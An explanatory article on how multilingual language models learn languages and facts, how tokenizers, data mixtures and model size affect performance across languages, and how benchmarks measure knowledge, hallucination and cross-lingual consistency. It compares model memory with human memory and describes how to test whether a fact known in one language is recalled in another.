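# How much multilingual language models know, and how to check and control it across languages

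## Why one language model answers in many languages

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A multilingual model does this in dozens or hundreds of languages with a single set of learned numbers, and on more subjects than any one person masters. How well it answers depends on the language of the question. A model that gives a fact correctly in English may get it wrong in Swahili or leave it out in Korean, and a developer who reads neither Swahili nor Korean will not notice. Developers therefore have to measure and correct what the model knows language by language.

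### One sentence in two languages

Before a language model can process "I play the cello" or its French equivalent, "Je joue du violoncelle", a program called the tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit, and each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A tokenizer might keep "I", "play" and "the" whole and cut "cello" into "c" and "ello". The model receives only the numbers, usually with no label identifying the sentence as English or French.

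For each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "I play the", instruments are likely, but so are "game" and "fool". After "Je joue du" the candidates differ, because "du" goes with masculine nouns: "piano" and "violoncelle" fit, while "guitare", which is feminine, does not. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next in the text. The penalty for a poor prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, averaged over the text:

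$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $w_i$ is the token at position $i$. Suppose "violoncelle" is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 2%, the loss at that position is 3.9; at 10% it is 2.3. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine the probabilities, and they contain everything the model retains from its training text.

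The first and largest stage of this process is pretraining. For example, the first generation of Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model family, had versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant through further training on examples, preferences or rewards.

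### Why the result need not resemble one speaker

Millions of people wrote the training text, each in their own languages. A model that had learned only English would have a high loss on French sentences, and a compromise between the two languages would predict neither well. The loss falls only if the model learns each language's patterns separately or finds patterns that work for several languages at once. The opening words of a text also reveal a lot about its language, its subject and the sort of person writing, so a model that predicts well makes its continuation depend on them. If a text begins in French about a string quartet, the probable continuation is also in French and about the quartet.

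The formula above has no term that compares the model's French with its English. If French texts give one date for a concert and English texts another, the model achieves the lowest loss by reproducing each date in the language where it appeared. Nothing in pretraining requires a model to have one memory behind all its languages, as a human polyglot more or less does. Consistency across languages can arise because shared patterns save capacity, but it is a by-product, which is why the same model can be right in one language and wrong in another.

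A model's ability in a given language can come from three sources: text in that language, translations and mixed-language text that ended up in the training data, and transfer from other languages.

### How much text each language has

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have a far smaller share of the web than their share of speakers would suggest. Researchers call a language high-resource if plenty of digital text exists for training and low-resource if little does, so a language with a very large number of speakers can still be low-resource.

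Languages differ greatly in how much training data they have. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses MADLAD-400, an open web corpus of more than 400 languages. In that corpus, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English. *ATLAS* also notes that Meta trained Llama 3, a prominent 2024 model, on only 8% non-English tokens.

Developers can change these proportions. A common method is to raise each language's amount of text to a power below one and divide the training in proportion to the results. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, used an exponent of 0.3, which shrinks a 333 to 1 gap between English and another language to about 6 to 1. One of the mixtures that Longpre and colleagues used was even more balanced, with English making up 5% of the training and most other languages 1.4% each. But when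 a smaller language gets a larger share, its text runs out, so the model processes the same documents many times and learns less from each further pass. This repetition visibly diminished the returns for Hindi and Swahili in Longpre and colleagues' experiments.

Training a model on a deliberately multilingual mixture of text does seem to improve its performance across languages. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English, and on Global-MMLU, its multilingual version. Apertus-8B, which was trained on such a mixture, scored 61.6% in English, and OLMo2-7B, a model of similar size trained mainly on English, scored 60.5%. On the multilingual version, Apertus-8B scored 55.3% and OLMo2-7B scored 41.1%. The two models differ in other ways too, but because their English scores are so close, the 14-point gap is hard to explain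 without the difference in training text.

### Translations that arrived by accident

Around 2020, researchers noticed that models trained on supposedly English text could handle other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, looked for the reason in the training data. They ran an automatic language classifier over six English corpora of the time, then checked 200 of the flagged lines in each by hand. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but the corpora were so large that this still came to as much as 406 million tokens.

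They then tested the models trained on such text at labelling parts of speech in about 50 languages. For RoBERTa, one of these English models, performance correlated more strongly with the amount of stray text in each language than with the language's similarity to English. They did not retrain a model on cleaned text to test whether the stray text caused this performance.

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. They split the data into stretches of at most 2,048 tokens and searched for any that contained both English and one of 44 other languages. These mixed stretches made up 1.4% of the total, and stretches with at least one sentence and its translation made up 0.34%.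 They found more than 30 million translated pairs, including thousands for even the language with the fewest.

Most mixed text is nothing like a phrasebook. In a hand-checked sample of 100 English–French stretches, 24 had unrelated content that merely shared a web page, 21 cited names or titles in the original language, and 10 came from people switching languages in conversation. Translations made up 20, and another 20 had looser links, such as a summary in one language of something said in the other. (The last five were errors of the classifier.)

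To see whether the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without them, replacing them with other text to keep the total the same. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the translations were only 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them cut the score for translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1. With 8 billion parameters, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. When they removed all the non-English text they could find, the larger model still scored 17.3, but it could translate only languages written in the Latin alphabet. Some non-English text surely slipped past the filters, but the results suggest that larger models depend less on ready-made translations and learn more from weak signals such as shared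 spellings.

### What one language gains from another

Those shared spellings allow a simple form of cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses in one language something it learned from text in another. "Violoncelle" looks like "violoncello", and both words appear near the names of the same composers and instruments, so a model can save capacity by treating them alike. Transfer is also possible partly because models form internal representations of meanings that several languages share.

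Longpre and colleagues measured how much training on one language helps a model learn another. They first trained a model on one language, say Catalan, for 42 billion tokens and recorded its loss. Then they trained a second model on half Catalan and half Spanish, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss on Catalan. If Spanish neither helps nor harms, the second model needs 84 billion tokens, of which 42 billion are Catalan, and the score is zero. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is +0.5. A negative score means that the second language made the first harder to learn.

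Researchers measured how much training on one language helps another for 80 language pairs, and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training signals. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, and French for 16. Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same language family. The average score was negative both for pairs with a common script (−0.23) and for pairs without one (−0.39), which means that adding a second language typically hurt more than it helped in a 2-billion-parameter model that split its training equally between the two.

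*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) compared English with Russian, a close relative, as the dominant language in the training mix for Slavic languages. The two worked equally well when the dominant language made up no more than half of the training text. Russian was slightly better only when it took up 60% or more and left the smaller languages very little text of their own. A related language therefore seems to matter most when a language's own text is scarce. Combining English and Russian worked best.

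Transfer can also cause mistakes. A literal French translation of "I play the cello" would be "Je joue le violoncelle", which French speakers reject. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, collected 5,583 sentence pairs of this sort in seven languages and tested which sentence in each pair 39 models rated as more probable. The models often preferred the construction borrowed from English. In a further test entirely in Japanese, they had more trouble rejecting constructions taken from English than those taken from five other languages. A model that writes good French may also fail to recall in French what it learned from English text.

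It is therefore risky to predict a model's performance in a language from the amount of text alone. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, gave short comprehension questions in 12 languages to three models that are now well behind the best available. None of them did best in English. GPT-4o answered 94% correctly in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 82% in English, but only 59% in Japanese, which has an enormous amount of digital text. Human readers scored between 94% and 98% in every language. Across all three models, accuracy was higher in languages closer to Spanish, but this finding deserves some caution because the researchers chose Spanish as the reference point after it had scored highest. The Catalan result is what we would expect if a smaller language benefits from its similarity to a larger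 one.

### What an added language costs

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and every language needs some of them for its vocabulary, its grammar and the facts that appear only in its texts. In 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook reported that adding languages helps at first, especially for low-resource languages, but past a certain point it lowers performance in the languages already included. They called this the curse of multilinguality.

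Later work has tried to state the price with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs that predict the loss of a larger one. From 774 experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Longpre and colleagues derived this one:

$$\text{loss} = c + \frac{a\,K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{K^{0.04}\,D^{\beta}}$$

$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens in the language under test. The other letters are fitted constants, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity. It grows slowly as languages are added, because its fitted exponent of $K$ is only 0.11. The third term is the loss due to limited text. It shrinks a little as $K$ rises, because transfer between languages slightly reduces how much text each one needs, and this offsets part of the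 curse.

Under the law, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without worsening performance in any of them needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many training tokens in total, which is 32% fewer per language. Together, these increases require about 3.8 times the computation, compared with 4 times for four separate models that each cover a quarter of the languages. On these figures, a single model saves only a little training computation, and the better argument for it is that the developer has just one model to run and maintain.

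Foroutan and colleagues found that adding languages barely hurt a model's performance. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, kept English at 40%, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the languages kept their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When small languages got a larger share, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss on other languages rose by up to 0.1. They blame limited model capacity and the poor quality of much low-resource text, not the number of languages itself.

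The two results conflict less than they appear to. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share of the training data, so each added language competed with the others on equal terms. When languages keep their natural proportions, the 400th contributes so little text that it barely affects the others, and the model learns little of it for the same reason. A developer who keeps those proportions therefore avoids most of the curse of multilinguality but serves most small languages poorly.

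Another remedy is to add capacity without adding much computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many blocks of parameters, called experts, and only one or a few experts process each token. Dag and colleagues extended small models from 12 languages to 200 and gave the original 12 as much text as before. The loss on those 12 rose by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by 0.014, or 83% less, in a model with 32 experts. Two repetitions at one model size gave reductions of 83% and 66%, so the benefit looks more certain than its exact size.

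They expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 and found that it took 1.92 times the original computation to bring the average loss over the original 50 back to where it had been. Even then, 32 of the 50 were worse off than before, but improvements in the other 18 offset this in the average. A configuration that left none of the 50 worse off used 2.32 times the original computation. So a vendor can truthfully say that adding languages did no harm on average even if most of the original languages got worse.

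It is uncertain how far these findings extend to the largest commercial models. Longpre and colleagues found, encouragingly, that the penalty shrank as models grew. But when Dag and colleagues applied their formula to a model with 1.15 billion active parameters, twice the size of any used to fit it, the typical error per language was 0.17, about double the penalty they were trying to explain. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts each language's loss from the combined transfer it receives from all the others. It reports a good fit, but also only on models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters.

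### Why the same sentence can cost more

Languages also differ in how many tokens they need to say the same thing. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary with an algorithm that gives entries to the letter sequences that occur most often in a sample of text. An English-based tokenizer will therefore probably have a single token for each common English word. Basque sequences are rare in most samples, so the same tokenizer may have to cut the Basque sentence "Txeloa jotzen dut" ("I play the cello") into eight pieces, something like "T-x-elo-a jot-zen d-ut".

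Blevins and Zettlemoyer report that the tokenizers of two English models, BERT and RoBERTa, used an average of 2.66 and 2.59 tokens per word on a collection of Basque sentences. The tokenizer of XLM-R, a multilingual model from the same period, used 1.78. These tokenizers are old, but the comparison shows how much the token count depends on the text sample used to build the vocabulary.

A model computes token by token, so more tokens mean slower answers, and higher bills where a provider charges by the token. They also take up more of the context window, the maximum length of text a model can take into account at once. Apertus 1.5 has a window of 262,144 tokens, which would hold about 147,000 words of Basque at 1.78 tokens per word, but only 99,000 at 2.66. A training budget counted in tokens also covers less text when each word takes more tokens. In the worst case, text is lost, as when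 BERT and the English model T5 replaced many words in some non-Latin scripts with a placeholder for "unknown".

A larger vocabulary would help, but it takes more memory and still has to cover many languages. Apertus 1.0's vocabulary had 131,072 entries, or about 131 per language if divided equally among 1,000 languages, although related languages share many entries in practice. Foroutan and colleagues considered building their own tokenizer for 1,834 languages but judged it impractical without a much larger vocabulary. They warned that the existing tokenizer they used may have hurt performance in smaller languages. A multilingual vocabulary also makes training less efficient for well-served languages. Longpre and colleagues found that a model trained only on English needs more computation to reach a given loss with a multilingual vocabulary than with an English one.

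### What post-training adds

A pretrained model can often do more in a language than its output suggests. Given the question "How do you say 'I play the cello' in French?", it may continue with another question, because questions tend to follow one another on a page of exercises. When Briakou and colleagues prompted PaLM to translate from English, they put the name of the target language before the blank. With the name in English, as in "French:", PaLM produced text in the right language only 69% of the time. With the name in the language itself, as in "Français:", the figure rose to 97%, and translation quality also improved.

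Post-training makes these abilities easier to call on. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on questions paired with good answers, using the same loss as before. Later steps score complete answers. Preference training raises the probability of the better of two answers, such as "Je joue du violoncelle" over "Je joue le violoncelle". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Xu and colleagues used all three to train Apertus 1.5, and added a stage that trains the smaller model to follow a published charter of principles.

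This material covers far fewer languages than the pretraining text does. A crawler can collect millions of Basque web pages, but somebody has to write, translate or at least check each example answer in Basque, including those that show when to decline a request or admit ignorance. Where a language has no such examples, the model's behavior as an assistant depends on how well what it learned in English and a few other languages carries over.

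## Measuring how much a model knows and comparing it with a person

Suppose someone asks a model where the cellist Pablo Casals was born, and it answers "El Vendrell", a town in Catalonia. The answer is correct, but whether the model knows the fact depends on how much more than one correct answer we require.

The loosest standard is one correct answer, and most published scores use it. A model can meet it by luck, which is unlikely with questions about small Catalan towns but quite likely with yes-or-no questions. A stricter standard is to ask the question in several ways and give credit only if every answer is right. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of five wordings, and the chances are independent, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. The chances are never fully independent, so the real figure is between 33% and 80%. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks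 AI models, applies this idea to multiple-choice decisions in its AA-Symmetry test, which reorders or rewords the options, or negates the question, and checks whether the model's decision remains consistent.

The strictest standard requires a model to answer when it can and to decline when it cannot, which researchers call abstention. If a model supplies a birthplace for a cellist who never existed, the user cannot tell its correct answers from its invented ones.

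### Questions that have no answer

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this strictest standard with 960 answerable questions from existing quizzes on subjects such as medicine and general trivia, and 240 questions with no supportable answer. Some of the 240 ask about invented people or institutions. Others ask for a connection that nobody has documented, or leave out a detail needed to settle on one answer. The score is the share of all questions where the model gives the correct answer or, if there is no supportable answer, responds that it doesn't know.

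They tested nine models whose parameters anyone can download, the largest with 24 billion. Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, but it also declined 36% of the answerable ones. Llama-3-8B almost never declined an answerable question, but it made up answers to nearly nine in ten of the unanswerable ones. The best of the nine, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 48% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 92% of the unanswerable ones, for a score of 0.57. A program that declined every question would have scored 0.20, higher than three of the nine models.

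These scores are fragile. Rewording the instructions changed Llama-3-8B's score by up to 0.16, although its parameters stayed the same. Meng and colleagues also found that a simple classifier that used only words and letter sequences, with clues such as "observatory" and "festival", could rank the unanswerable questions above the answerable ones almost perfectly. A model might therefore decline to answer because a question looks odd, without assessing what it knows.

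### AA-Omniscience

The most prominent test that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, also from Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program running GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each has a short, exact answer that normally only a specialist would know. One asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. (It is 24.8.)

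The questions are closed-book, meaning that the model has to answer from its parameters, without search or supplied documents. Its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. An automated judge, which is a language model that grades the answers of another, then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer of "25" for the coke counts as partially correct. The score is

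$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where $c$, $p$ and $i$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and $a$ is the number of abstentions. Take a test of 100 questions. A model that answers all of them and gets 40 right and 60 wrong scores −20. A model that gets only 35 right but declines 45 and gets 20 wrong scores +15.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The rate is $i/(p+i+a)$, the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It is 100% for the first model in the example and 31% for the second. People often misread a rate of 50% as meaning that half of the model's answers are false. The rate is also a poor guide on its own. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis'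 *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, 1%, which it can only have reached by declining nearly every question it would have got wrong.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% means that it answered about 49% incorrectly and scored roughly −10. OpenAI's models then improved in accuracy but not in hallucination rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, with a hallucination rate of 86%. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 65% accuracy and a score of 43.

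In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which left 3,000. Scores on this version, v1.1, are not comparable with earlier ones. The table combines Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with the figures Artificial Analysis (2026) published for Google's two Gemini 4 models. The shares of wrong and declined answers, and the accuracy of Opus 5.5, are calculated from the published numbers and rounded.

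| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but Carbon ranked first. Excluding partial answers, Carbon was right about 92% of the time when it answered, and Fable about 76%. Fable is more useful to someone who can check every answer, but Carbon is safer for someone who can't.

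The models' ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses $w$ points and a right one earns one point, a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds $w/(1+w)$. AA-Omniscience uses $w = 1$, so the threshold is 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might use 0.5, which would lower the threshold to 33% and put Carbon, Opus and Fable within about a point of each other. If a wrong answer loses nine points, as might suit questions about drug doses, Argon leads with about 29 and Fable scores far below zero. The models might well behave differently if their instructions stated such a penalty. Anyone choosing a model should therefore decide on $w$ before looking at a leaderboard.

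The overall score also does not show differences between subjects. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Larger models tended to know more, but their hallucination rates were not consistently lower.

AA-Omniscience's questions are all in English and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries, so it cannot show whether a model recalls the same facts in another language, such as Swahili. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which may favor models from the same family. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth at launch. The ranking also goes out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page describes a model released in November 2026 that leads the company's broader Intelligence Index.

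Developers who want to measure how much a model knows about their own subject will need their own questions, and a small set gives only a rough estimate. When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions and about 3 with 1,000.

### Questions from a database and facts in bulk

Somebody has to choose the questions in any fixed test set, and once the questions are public, they may end up in the next model's training text. One remedy is to generate new questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Casals, place of birth, El Vendrell".

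*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picks a random subject from such a graph and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. A program first compares the answer with an encyclopedia description to check whether the model is writing about the right subject. If it is, other programs check the three facts. *KGHaluBench* reports failures at the first step as hallucinations of breadth and failures at the second as hallucinations of depth. It also weights the results by difficulty, since a question about an obscure painting is harder than one about a film star. It estimates difficulty from such things as page views and the number of links to the subject.

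Each correct fact earns one point, and so does declining the whole question. A model should therefore answer if it expects to get more than one of the three facts right. A model that always declined would still get a third of the raw points. Always declining earns nothing on AA-Omniscience, so a model tuned to do well on one test may do worse on the other. The automatic checks agreed with human judges only 79% of the time on the subject and 88% on the facts. A fact that the model leaves out counts as wrong, even if the model would have given it when asked directly. The test can only cover what the graph contains.

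Another approach is to use the model's own answers to choose what to ask it next. For *GPTKB*, first released in 2024, Yujia Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, for facts about one starting subject, then for facts about every named person, place or thing in its answers, and so on. This produced more than 100 million statements about 2.9 million subjects. The method avoids relying on the testers' own idea of what matters, and it shows which subjects the model produces many statements about and which it produces few about. But the output mixes knowledge with invention, so somebody still has to check it. It also leaves out knowledge that can't be written as facts about a subject, such as how to hold a cello bow.

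### How many bits a model can hold

A model's size limits how much it can memorize. Researchers measure this limit with invented data whose information content they can calculate. For example, recording one town picked at random from 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities and employers. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a town picked at random from about 1,000 would take up five parameters. With only 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. It isn't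 surprising that the two papers' figures differ, since the first measured facts learned from sentences and the second measured raw memorization.

The two estimates imply that a model with 70 billion parameters, such as the larger version of Apertus, can store roughly 140 to 250 billion bits, or 18 to 32 gigabytes. That is less than 0.02 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, so the model cannot have kept most of its training text in any exact form. This is an extrapolation, because both estimates come from models much smaller than today's commercial ones.

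A model's capacity also doesn't show which facts it has stored or whether it can produce them. In an earlier part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, each written in a single wording. The models could reproduce the text, but they correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about people whose biographies had appeared only in that form. When the biographies appeared in several wordings and with their sentences in different orders, the models answered more than 90% correctly.

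### A lifetime of words

Matthias Mehl and colleagues (2007) recorded university students through the day and estimated that they spoke about 16,000 words daily. If a person hears that many words every day for 80 years, the total is about 470 million. Marc Brysbaert (2019) combined the results of 190 studies and estimated that the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction is 238 words a minute. At that speed, two hours of reading a day for 70 years adds about 730 million words. A keen reader therefore takes in about 1.2 billion words in a lifetime, or about 1.6 billion tokens if an English word is roughly 1.3 tokens.

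Apertus trained on about 10,000 times as much. A person reading day and night at Brysbaert's speed would need about 92,000 years to finish the training text.

This counts only words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has received at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. His comparison depends on how one counts the signals in the optic nerve, and most of that data is repetitive, but it is still a good reason not to assume that people learn only from text.

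Human memory is harder to measure. Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated it from experiments on how much people retain of what they read and see, and how fast they forget it. His different methods gave results around one billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The 70-billion-parameter model could hold about 140 times as much at 2 bits per parameter. I would not put much weight on the exact ratio, but the order of magnitude is informative. A person retains perhaps one bit for every word they encounter, while the model retains about a hundredth of a bit per token. Landauer suspected that people recall things so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs for storage.

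Saima Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of 34 polyglots, defined as people who speak at least five languages. Sixteen of them knew ten or more, and one reported some ability in 54. In 2004, Katrin Amunts and colleagues examined the brain of Emil Krebs, a German diplomat who died in 1930. He was reputed to speak more than 60 languages, but nobody tested him with modern methods.

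The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli tested Christopher, an exceptional language learner, over several years and described him in *The Mind of a Savant* (1995). He could use some 15 to 20 languages to varying degrees. He picked up words and word endings very quickly, but his sentences often kept the structure of English, which resembles the models' preference for a literal translation of "I play the cello".

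Apertus' training text includes 1,000 languages, far more than any polyglot speaks. But the presence of a language in the training text doesn't show that the model knows it, just as reading a few pages of Basque doesn't make a person a Basque speaker. Ordinary readers also outscored the older models in Moskvina and colleagues' comprehension tests.

### How a model's recall differs from a person's

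How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from about 25% with around 10 such documents to over 55% with around 10,000. When they retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, it did worse on the matching questions, so the relationship is at least partly causal.

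People, like models, remember repeated facts better. But a person can learn a neighbor's name from one introduction and can remember a single remark for decades if it mattered. Pretraining has no comparable way of marking a sentence as important. A model that can recount the history of the plague may know nothing about a local outbreak mentioned on only three web pages, while a village doctor may know about it in detail.

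A model may also know a fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on sentences about invented people, such as one saying that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Models trained on the fact in that order could not name the composer when given the title, and they assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. In the paper's test on real celebrities, GPT-4 named the celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

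The results for invented people rule out frequency as the explanation. Frequency could have explained the celebrity result alone, because web pages mention Tom Cruise's mother mostly in connection with her son. The likely cause is the training method. Learning to predict B after A adjusts the model's response to A, but nothing requires a matching change in its response to B. People have a mild form of the same problem, such as difficulty reciting the alphabet backwards, but someone who learns that Hawthorne wrote *Abyssal Melodies* can normally say who wrote it.

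Later work has reduced the reversal curse, but models trained in the ordinary way still have it. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, which largely fixed the problem in their tests. Shen Nie and colleagues (2025) built LLaDA, a model that learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next token. It was better than GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a poem, but worse at supplying the next one. Even models with the curse can reverse a fact given in the prompt, and a model that reasons before answering may list candidates and check each in the direction it knows. The curse therefore matters most for rare facts that texts state in only one order, and a tester should ask for those in both directions.

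Models also have no dependable memory of where they learned something. Training adjusts the same parameters for every document and keeps no record of which document caused which change. A model asked for a source has to generate one as it would any other text. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test in which researchers checked whether cited sources existed and whether they supported the claims. On research questions without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had error rates of 38.6% for references and 83.9% for content. With search, the rates fell to 7% and 29.5%. The model is no longer current, but the gap between the two rates shows why it is necessary to check that a source supports the claim as well as that it exists.

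People also forget their sources, but they can usually say whether they saw something themselves, heard it from a friend or read it somewhere, which helps them decide how much to trust it.

Finally, language models have read about physical sensations but have never felt them. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with human ratings. The models' ratings were close to people's on abstract qualities such as pleasantness, less close on sensory qualities, and least close on bodily actions. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual qualities. So part of the gap comes from the type of training data, and more varied data may reduce it.

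### What breadth is worth

Broad knowledge is most useful when a problem involves more than one specialty. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and that an unconnected group described fish oil as having the opposite effects. A model trained on both groups of papers could at least make the connection that nobody had made before him, and it could do the same with papers in Japanese and Portuguese. The best models now answer around two thirds of AA-Omniscience's questions, across 42 topics, which probably no one person could do from memory.

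This knowledge is still useful when a model can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to recognize an acronym or a technical term before it can look for the right thing. But a model that knows little can still be a good choice for work with search if it recognizes its limits, because it will look things up when it should.

Users judge a model as they would judge a person. Someone who correctly explains a rare point of contract law has usually studied law and will know the basics, so one good answer is strong evidence that the next will be good too, but it is much weaker evidence when it comes from a model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations of a system after seeing it answer a question. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them,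 because their successes had led people to trust them too much.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when they were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

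## Testing whether a fact known in one language can be recalled in another

A model asked where Pablo Casals was born may answer "El Vendrell" in English and "Barcelona" in Swahili. To measure how often this happens, a tester asks the model the same questions in both languages and compares the two answers to each question.

### Preparing and running the test

The tester first chooses facts with one short, stable answer. Even simple questions can fail this requirement. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) generated questions from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. An automated judge rated 25% of their birthplace questions ambiguous, largely because different people share a name.

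The next step is to write questions that give the same information in every language. A question about "Survivor" may be clear to an Israeli reading it in Hebrew but unclear in Korean, so annotators for *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) changed "Survivor" to the Israeli adaptation of "Survivor" before translation.

Then the tester decides which questions should have the same answer in every language. A question about Casals's birthplace should, but a culture-dependent question may not. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Should I leave a tip after dining at a restaurant?", which would normally get a yes in English and a no in Japanese. A consistency score that includes such questions penalizes the model for correct answers.

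Each question should go into a new conversation, so that the English answer can't help with the Swahili one. It also helps to ask every question at least twice in the same language, to see how much the results vary by chance. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) slightly changed prompts and settings and found that results on individual questions varied most in low-resource languages. If a model gets 80 questions right in English and only 70 of them right again on a second run, some of its disagreement between English and Swahili is noise.

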